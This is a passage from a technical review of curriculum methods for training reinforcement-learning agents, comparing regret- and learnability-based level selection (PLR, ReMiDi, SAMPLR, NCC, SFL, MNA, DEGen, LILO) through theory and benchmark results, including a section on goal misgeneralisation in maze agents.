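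The problem is clearest in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and the reward is +1 for choosing it and −1 for any other. On the remaining levels the answer is hidden and the rewards are +10 and −10. Guessing there yields about −9.7 on average, a regret of 19.7, whereas regret on a visible level cannot exceed 2. Agents trained with ReMiDi and Robust PLR both found the hidden lever about one time in 64, the best possible rate, so both satisfy minimax regret. But when the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly, while Robust PLR's was effectively guessing.

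The last test used four simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator. On some levels, the robot had to walk while the level distorted its motor commands. On others, it had to guess whether one command should be positive or negative, with a reward of +10,000 for a correct guess and −10,000 for a wrong one. The table gives the average return over ten training runs for walking without distortion.

| Robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
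|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues say they designed the tests to contain irreducible regret, and in the Brax test the guess is worth far more reward than the robot can get by walking. They acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some, one policy could do well on every level, and the usual rough estimates of regret also made the problem less severe. They expect stagnation to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

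ReMiDi also has to determine which trajectories are possible on which levels. The test environments were deterministic, so it could do this by replaying the agent's actions. In a stochastic environment, the random seed would have to be part of the level, or the algorithm would need a learned model of which trajectories are likely.

In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) describe a possible case of regret stagnation outside purpose-built tests. They trained agents in Kinetix, a large collection of generated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, PLR kept prioritizing levels with low success rates and low learnability. They note the resemblance to regret stagnation but do not establish that the regret was irreducible. They offer another explanation, that the agent's network had deteriorated during training and become less able to learn.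 Limiting the size of the network's weights substantially raised returns under the same curriculum rule, so the original agents had not learned all they could.

### Learning the wrong odds

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) had already described another problem that hidden facts cause. An agent that cannot observe a fact has to act on how likely it is to be true. The agent learns this likelihood from its training levels, and a curriculum changes how often the fact is true in those levels. If ice is rare on real roads but common in training, a self-driving car may learn to drive slowly in fine weather.

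In the first experiment, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct on 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana is correct on 30% and gives 10. Always choosing the banana is best, with an average reward of 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. But a regret-maximising curriculum favours levels where the agent's current choice is wrong. Robust PLR's curriculum kept switching between the fruits, and its agent did worse than one trained by domain randomisation. Using the curriculum to set only the rooms, and sampling the correct fruit at its true odds, solved the problem.

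That simple fix is less suitable when the agent needs practice with a rare event. In one car-racing simulator, invisible black ice covers about 6% of the track on average, so an agent trained at the true odds seldom meets it. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the curriculum choose icy tracks without teaching the agent that ice is more common than it is. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact state, redraws the ice from its true distribution given what the agent has observed so far, and carries out the agent's action. The agent learns from that result.

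| Average return on Formula 1 tracks | True ice rate | Ice on 40% of track |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |
| Robust PLR, ice drawn at true odds | 618 | 75 |
| DR | 581 | 95 |
| Robust PLR | 543 | 43 |

Robust PLR trained its agent on less ice than DR did. Jiang and colleagues think this is because clear tracks offer higher returns and so allow higher regret.

SAMPLR needs the true distribution of the hidden fact and a simulator that can be set to any state. Monette (2025) writes in *On Unsupervised Environment Design* that such solutions "don't really scale". SAMPLR also assumes that the curriculum can still pick every level that occurs in deployment. Beukman and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the adversary picks only levels with irreducible regret.

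### Why training may not reach equilibrium

BLP and SAMPLR both change what the agent learns at equilibrium, but neither comes with a proof that training reaches equilibrium. Mead and colleagues still state the guarantee only for the case where training converges.

Training need not reach an exact equilibrium. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if the adversary always finds levels within η of the agent's largest regret, and the agent comes within ε of the lowest regret that any policy could achieve against that adversary, then the agent's worst-case regret is within ε + η of the minimum. The difficulty is training a neural network to get that close to the best possible policy.

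Dennis and colleagues' proof treats the game as a finite table, with a row for each deterministic policy and a column for each level. Each side chooses probabilities over its own options, and the expected payoff is linear in those probabilities, so an equilibrium must exist. PAIRED instead adjusts the weights of neural networks. The payoff is neither convex in the agent's weights nor concave in the adversary's, so either side can get stuck at a point that is only locally good. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) points out that the table is therefore a poor model of the training problem, and that optimisation theory offers no convergence guarantee for such games without further assumptions.

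Gradient-based learning can fail to reach equilibrium even in a very simple game. If one player changes x to lower the payoff xy and the other changes y to raise it, the equilibrium is x = y = 0. When both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so they spiral away from it. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) proved that unequal step sizes can prevent this kind of failure when the payoff is concave in the maximising player's variable.

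### NCC and its convergence theorem

Monette developed NCC (NonConvex-Concave optimisation for UED) while visiting FLAIR from the University of California, Irvine. It rewrites the game so that Lin and colleagues' result applies. The adversary no longer builds levels. It has a fixed, finite set of N levels and assigns each a probability y_i:

$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\; f(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, s_i(x) + \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \log y_i$$

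Here x stands for the agent's weights and s_i(x) for its regret on level i. The first term is the agent's average regret, which is linear in y. The second is entropy, weighted by α, and it is larger when the adversary spreads its probability over more levels. Entropy makes the objective strongly concave in y, so the adversary has exactly one best distribution for any given agent, and that distribution shifts smoothly as the agent changes. The adversary also has a much higher learning rate than the agent, so it can stay close to its best distribution while the agent slowly reduces its regret against that distribution.

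Without a minimum probability for each level, y_i is proportional to exp(s_i/α) in the best distribution. For three levels with regrets of 0.1, 0.7 and 0, and α = 0.5, the probabilities are 19%, 65% and 16%. A smaller α puts more probability on the level with the highest regret.

The theorem states that, after a finite number of updates, the algorithm finds weights x\* for which

$$\left\lVert \nabla_x \max_y f(x^{*}, y) \right\rVert < \epsilon$$

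In other words, the policy is near-stationary, meaning that small changes to the agent's weights barely affect its result against the best adversary. Monette and colleagues describe the algorithm as converging to a "locally optimal policy", but a near-stationary point may not be locally optimal. An agent that fails most levels can satisfy the condition if no small change helps it. Finding the global optimum is NP-hard in general, as Lin and colleagues note, so no efficient method is likely to guarantee it. The theorem also applies to the best iterate, a policy that occurs during training but may not be the last one.

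The proof assumes bounded rewards, episodes of limited length and a smooth policy that gives every action some minimum probability. The score must be regret or negative return, so that the adversary's gain matches the agent's loss. The result covers only the N chosen levels, not the whole level space.

Entropy also changes the objective, whose maximum over y can exceed the agent's largest regret by up to α log N. In Minigrid, with 4,000 levels and an α of 0.032 for regret, that is about 0.27 on a task where returns never exceed 1. Lowering α narrows this gap, but the theorem's bound on the number of updates grows as 1/α².

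An entropy bonus does not prevent stagnation either. With an entropy coefficient of α = 0.032, the optimal distribution makes a T-maze with regret 1 about 23 times as likely as a maze with regret 0.9, and about six million times as likely once regret on the maze falls to 0.5.

The version of NCC used for the main results differs from the one the theorem covers. It trains the agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead of the simple gradient method in the proof. In Minigrid and XLand-Minigrid it keeps replacing low-scoring levels with new ones, so the level set is not fixed. It also allows scores other than regret, and the XLand-Minigrid settings list α as 0, which removes the strong concavity that the proof needs. Monette and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the practical method is "not even provably convergent". In Minigrid, they also tested a version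 that follows the theory, and they describe its performance as competitive.

### Choosing between regret and learnability

One of the scores Monette and colleagues tried is generalised learnability, which extends learnability to deterministic tasks with graded outcomes:

$$s(\pi, \lambda) = \sigma_{\lambda}\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\lambda} \mid \mu, \sigma^2)$$

For each level λ, μ_λ and σ_λ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns. 𝒩 is a bell curve centred on μ, the average of μ_λ across the buffer, and σ² is the variance of μ_λ. The curve lowers the score of levels whose mean return is far from μ. Standard deviation alone was not enough, because in several environments returns also varied widely on levels where the agent did very badly.

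This makes "intermediate difficulty" relative to the current buffer. Suppose the levels' mean scores average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bell curve then gives almost no weight to a pass-or-fail level that the agent solves half the time, although ordinary learnability would rank it highest. In Craftax, a complex survival game, NCC and SFL performed about equally well with the new score, and both beat PLR with MaxMC.

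In Minigrid, where a shortest-path calculation gives the best possible return, NCC with true regret had by far the best CVaR results, ahead of SFL and NCC with learnability. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC with learnability did best, but true regret is not available there, so the regret-based version of NCC had to use PVL, a rough estimate of regret. Together, these results favour regret where a developer can compute it and learnability where only a rough estimate is available.

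The Minigrid result has two limitations. NCC evaluates the agent on its whole buffer at every update, and a run took about 62 minutes, compared with 28 for SFL on older graphics cards. Monette notes that so much evaluation may be infeasible in slower simulators. Minigrid is also a favourable setting for regret, because one agent can solve nearly every maze. The experiment did not test whether true regret keeps its advantage when the environment also contains levels like the T-mazes.

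## How well the trained agents generalise

An agent can fail to generalise in three ways. It can fail on unseen levels of the kind it trained on, solve those but fail on larger or more complex ones, or handle a new level skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal. Curricula based on regret or learnability might help with any of these failures, but success with one is weak evidence that they help with the others.

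### Unseen mazes of the same kind

FLAIR's library *JaxUED* provides short, mostly single-file versions of DR, PLR, Robust PLR, ACCEL and PAIRED, along with a maze environment, tools for generating and editing mazes, and a shortest-path solver. In most reinforcement-learning libraries, the reset function picks the level for each new episode. JaxUED's reset function must be given a level, so the curriculum algorithm always chooses it.

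The table compares running times for about 246 million steps of experience and success rates on a standard set of unseen mazes, averaged over ten training runs.

| | DR | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours, older code | 63 | not reported | 119 | 104 | 213 |
| Hours, JaxUED | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Solve rate, up to 60 walls in training | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
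| Solve rate, up to 25 walls in training | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 | not reported | 0.17 |

The older timings come from different hardware, so the speed-up of roughly 40 to 125 times is only approximate. More surprisingly, DR's solve rate came within 0.03 of PLR's and ACCEL's, although ACCEL was trained on more experience in this comparison. The reported solve rates with the earlier *minimax* library were 0.55 for DR and 0.73 for ACCEL.

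One possible reason is that when a training batch ends mid-episode, JaxUED's version of DR continues that episode in the next batch. Replay methods discard unfinished episodes and start the next batch on new levels. Earlier code did the same for DR, which *JaxUED* describes as potentially flawed. The researchers did not measure how much the change contributed.

The wall limit applies to the random mazes used in training, while the test mazes stay the same. With at most 25 walls, every method did worse and DR scored highest. It beat PLR by 0.07, less than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.12, so the result suggests that selection did not help but is weaker evidence that it did harm. Replay can only select from the mazes the generator produces, and a generator limited to 25 walls seldom produces one as intricate as the test mazes.

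Mead and colleagues later trained agents for much longer and tested them on eight hand-designed mazes. Agents trained with DR solved the mazes in 76% of attempts, compared with 83% for PLR with MaxMC and 88% for SFL. A curriculum can therefore help on ordinary mazes, but much of the agents' success there comes from training on many different mazes.

### More complex physics tasks

Training on random levels does far worse when few of them are useful. At FLAIR, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built Kinetix, an environment in which every task is a two-dimensional physics puzzle made of polygons, circles, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on how the parts fit together, this can mean walking, driving, grasping or playing pinball.

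The generator discards levels that an agent can solve by doing nothing, but it cannot generally detect impossible ones. Most random levels are trivial or unsolvable. The researchers trained agents on small, medium and large levels for 5 billion steps each, and tested them on 74 levels designed by hand. The agents had not seen these test levels, though the generator could in principle have produced them.

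SFL beat DR at all three sizes. On large levels, the agent trained with DR did worse than one acting at random. PLR and ACCEL, using MaxMC, did not significantly improve on DR at the medium or large size. The Kinetix results thus support selecting levels by learnability but not by the usual estimates of regret. Irreducible regret probably does not explain PLR's poor results, because the agent observes every object in the scene and one policy could in principle be optimal on every level.

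SFL's success rate also fell as levels grew, and on large levels it improved slowly and unevenly. Broad training was still a useful starting point. In one test level, a car must first drive away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on that level for a billion steps never reached the goal. The general agent, which had not seen the level, reached it about 5% of the time and needed only a little more training to reach it reliably. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was exceptional, occurring on only 2 of the 74 levels.

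### Mazes with keys

Mead and colleagues studied a simpler case in which one rare feature makes a level much harder. They added a key and a locked door to the usual grid maze. In most random layouts the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal, but in a few the door blocks the only route, so the agent must find the key first. All eight test mazes required the key.

Their regret estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), measures how far an episode falls short of the agent's best forecast during it. Let F_k be the return predicted from step t, revised k steps later to include the rewards received since:

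$$F_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j} r_{t+j} + \gamma^{k} V(s_{t+k}), \qquad \hat{G}_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le k \le n} F_k - F_n$$

MNA averages these differences over starting steps t and horizons n, giving longer horizons less weight. Suppose the agent forecasts 0.3 at the start, raises this to 0.8 when it sees the goal, and then fails and gets no reward. With no discounting, the difference over the whole episode is 0.8. PVL with λ set to 1 gives this episode a score of zero, because the return was lower than every forecast.

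If V were exact and the environment deterministic, some policy could achieve the highest F_k by repeating the agent's actions up to that point and then following its current policy. The best possible return would therefore be at least that high, which is the reasoning behind MNA. But a learned V can be too optimistic, which would give impossible levels high scores. To prevent this, MNA gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. As a result, it cannot identify solvable levels that the agent always fails.

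The second proposal, DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), trains a network to build levels, as PAIRED does. PAIRED's adversary gets feedback on a maze's difficulty only after finishing the whole maze, so it is difficult to work out which of dozens of placements mattered. DEGen starts with an unbuilt maze. Whenever unbuilt squares come into the agent's 5 by 5 view, the generator fills them in before the agent moves. The generator's reward for each choice is the part of the regret estimate that comes from the agent's steps between that choice and the next. The generator never has to design areas the agent does not visit.

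| Mean solve rate on key mazes | Trained on 13×13 | 17×17 | 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 0.52 | not reported | not reported |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.29 | not reported | not reported |
| SFL | 0.68 | not reported | not reported |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.72 | not reported | not reported |
| PLR with MNA | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen with MNA | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

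SFL did much worse than the methods that used MNA, but it beat DR and PLR with MaxMC. Mead and colleagues describe its result as poor and suggest that success rate alone may carry too little information here, because it ignores what happened during the episode. PAIRED did very badly. Its antagonist had trained on the same levels as the protagonist and had probably not learned to use the key either, so the adversary would have gained little by building mazes that required one.

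This experiment enlarged the training mazes to 17×17 and 21×21 but kept the test mazes the same. It therefore tests how well each method finds useful levels in a larger design space, not whether agents can solve larger mazes, which the 51×51 test of ACCEL examined. DEGen and PLR with MNA performed similarly at 17×17, and DEGen did far better at 21×21. DEGen took about 26 hours per run, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. The comparison gave each method the same number of policy updates, not the same computing time, so it does not show how PLR would have done with four times as much.

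MNA's advantage did not extend to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto storage squares. ACCEL solved 51% of attempts there with MaxMC and 21% with MNA. DEGen solved 49%, SFL 2% and DR none. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable. Mead and colleagues think many of the solvable levels are already hard, so a score that favours hard levels adds less. ACCEL could also add or remove one box and its storage square at a time, so it could increase the difficulty gradually.

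### Pursuing the intended goal

The third kind of failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designer did not intend. A high solve rate can hide this failure. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, since both rules earn almost the same reward in training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates expertly to the corner.

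In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether regret-based training prevents goal misgeneralization. The team came from seven institutions and included Dennis, by then at Google DeepMind. They distinguish ordinary levels, where pursuing the unintended goal also earns the best return on the intended one, from revealing levels, where it can lower the return on the intended goal by at least some amount C. The share of revealing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

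Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average return, as DR does. If training finds a policy within ε of the best average, and α is no greater than ε, that policy may pursue the unintended goal:

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

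If 1% of training mazes are revealing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, a loss so small that imperfect training may never correct it. The same mouse may fail every maze in deployment if all of them are revealing. The theorem shows that such a policy can count as nearly optimal, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

Under the second theorem, which concerns minimax regret, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has an average return within ε of the best possible, for any mixture of levels from the level space. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 on a revealing maze it fails, however rare such mazes are, so it cannot meet this condition when ε is small. This version of the theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole level, so one policy can be optimal on every level. If the agent observes only part of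 the level, the irreducible regret is added to the bound.

The experiments used three types of grid maze. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, so the mouse may learn to seek the dish instead. In the third, Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests, which give the reward. Collecting every key makes sense in ordinary levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, but wastes time in revealing levels, which have 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in the random generator and tested the agents only on revealing levels.

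| Share of revealing levels | Result |
|---|---|
| About 10% | DR generalises correctly in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests; below this it misgeneralises |
| 1% | DR generalises correctly in Cheese on a Dish; Robust PLR and ACCEL do so in Cheese in the Corner |
| 0.001%, the smallest non-zero share tested | ACCEL with exact regret remains robust in all three |

The regret-based methods usually worked by finding the rare revealing levels and replaying them. ACCEL's edits could make more revealing levels from existing ones but, in the main experiments, could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed edits that did this, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even if the generator never produced a revealing level.

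Keys and Chests was the exception. ACCEL did worse than DR there when it had to estimate regret as the best return ever achieved on a level minus the agent's current average. A revealing level has only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return on it by chance. The best recorded return therefore stays low, and so does the estimate, even when true regret is high. ACCEL then filled its buffer with the wrong levels and made the problem worse by copying and editing them. With exact regret, it generalised correctly. A test on ordinary levels would have missed the failure caused by the bad estimates.

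The developer does not need to know the unintended goal in advance, but the approach works only if training can reach levels that reveal that goal and the reward on those levels is correct. The second condition may be harder to meet, because a developer who overlooked a situation may also have specified the wrong reward for it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that learnability has not been studied in this context. The definitions suggest a weakness, though no experiment here has tested this inference. If the corner-seeking mouse always misses the cheese on a revealing level, its regret there is maximal, but its success rate is zero, and so is the level's learnability. SFL would therefore not select the level. Neither would MNA or any estimate based on the best past return, so only exact regret would select it.

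### Language models and world models

Learnability has been easier to carry over to language models than regret has. A mathematics question can serve as a level, with p as the model's success rate over several attempts. In *LILO*, a method from Foerster's group, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) sampled four times as many questions as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained it on those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p). They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that learnability sets an upper bound on how much one training step can improve the model, so a highly learnable question can produce a large improvement but isn't guaranteed to.

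| Training algorithm and questions | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, competition problems (MATH) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO, school problems (GSM8K) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO, mixed problems (ORZ57K) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

The last column shows how much sooner training with LILO reached the best accuracy achieved without it. LILO lengthened each PPO step from about 220 seconds to 280, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps is closer to a twofold reduction in time. VinePPO already makes many attempts at each question, so LILO added only a few per cent to its step time.

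The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and although they learned faster with LILO, they did not generalise better. On GSM8K, accuracy approached 95% on training questions but stayed below 60% on test questions, and LILO did not change the ratio between the two. It also barely improved a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, even though many learnable questions remained. Keeping a buffer of selected questions for many updates, an approach taken from SFL, caused severe overfitting, so LILO selects a new batch at every step.

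Other developers have used similar rules to choose training questions. Foster and colleagues report that DAPO, a training method for language models, discards questions the model always or never answers correctly. They also report that Kimi 1.5 was trained on questions sampled in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate on a question. This quantity equals regret if every question is solvable.

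World models extend these methods to settings without a simulator. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what an agent will see, and what reward it will get, after each action. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained one for each of seven Procgen games, using a million recorded steps from 200 levels. The agent then trained only on the model's predictions. For this training, a "level" was a recorded starting point and a number of steps to predict, and PLR chose which levels to repeat using a score similar to PVL.

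This curriculum beat random starting points and lengths on unseen levels of all seven real games, by 16% to 41%. In Jumper, for example, the average return rose from 4.11 to 5.78. Each figure comes from three runs, and each run took about four days on one graphics card. The gain is notable because PVL tracked regret badly in JaxNav, but the experiment did not compare PVL with learnability or any other score. The recordings also limit how varied the curriculum can be, and a surprisingly good outcome may come from an error in the world model that the agent should not learn from.

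*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, from Imperial College London, gives the generator far more freedom by having a language model write the code for new levels of the survival game Craftax. The model can change the map, the starting equipment and some of the rules, and it builds on earlier levels selected by learnability. The resulting agents averaged a return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best baseline, which was ordinary training with no curriculum. PLR, SFL and DR scored lower than that baseline. These three methods could choose only among random maps, which do not control the sequence of skills that makes Craftax hard.

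Most of the improvement came from the new levels rather than the learnability score. Choosing the earlier level at random still gave 46.44, while letting the language model set goals but not change the levels gave 42.82. Learnability mattered most late in the game, where removing it cut success against one advanced enemy from 14.7% to 0.6%. The paper proposes adding a measure of how fast the success rate is changing, to stop learnability from repeatedly selecting levels decided by luck. The measure would be zero on such levels.
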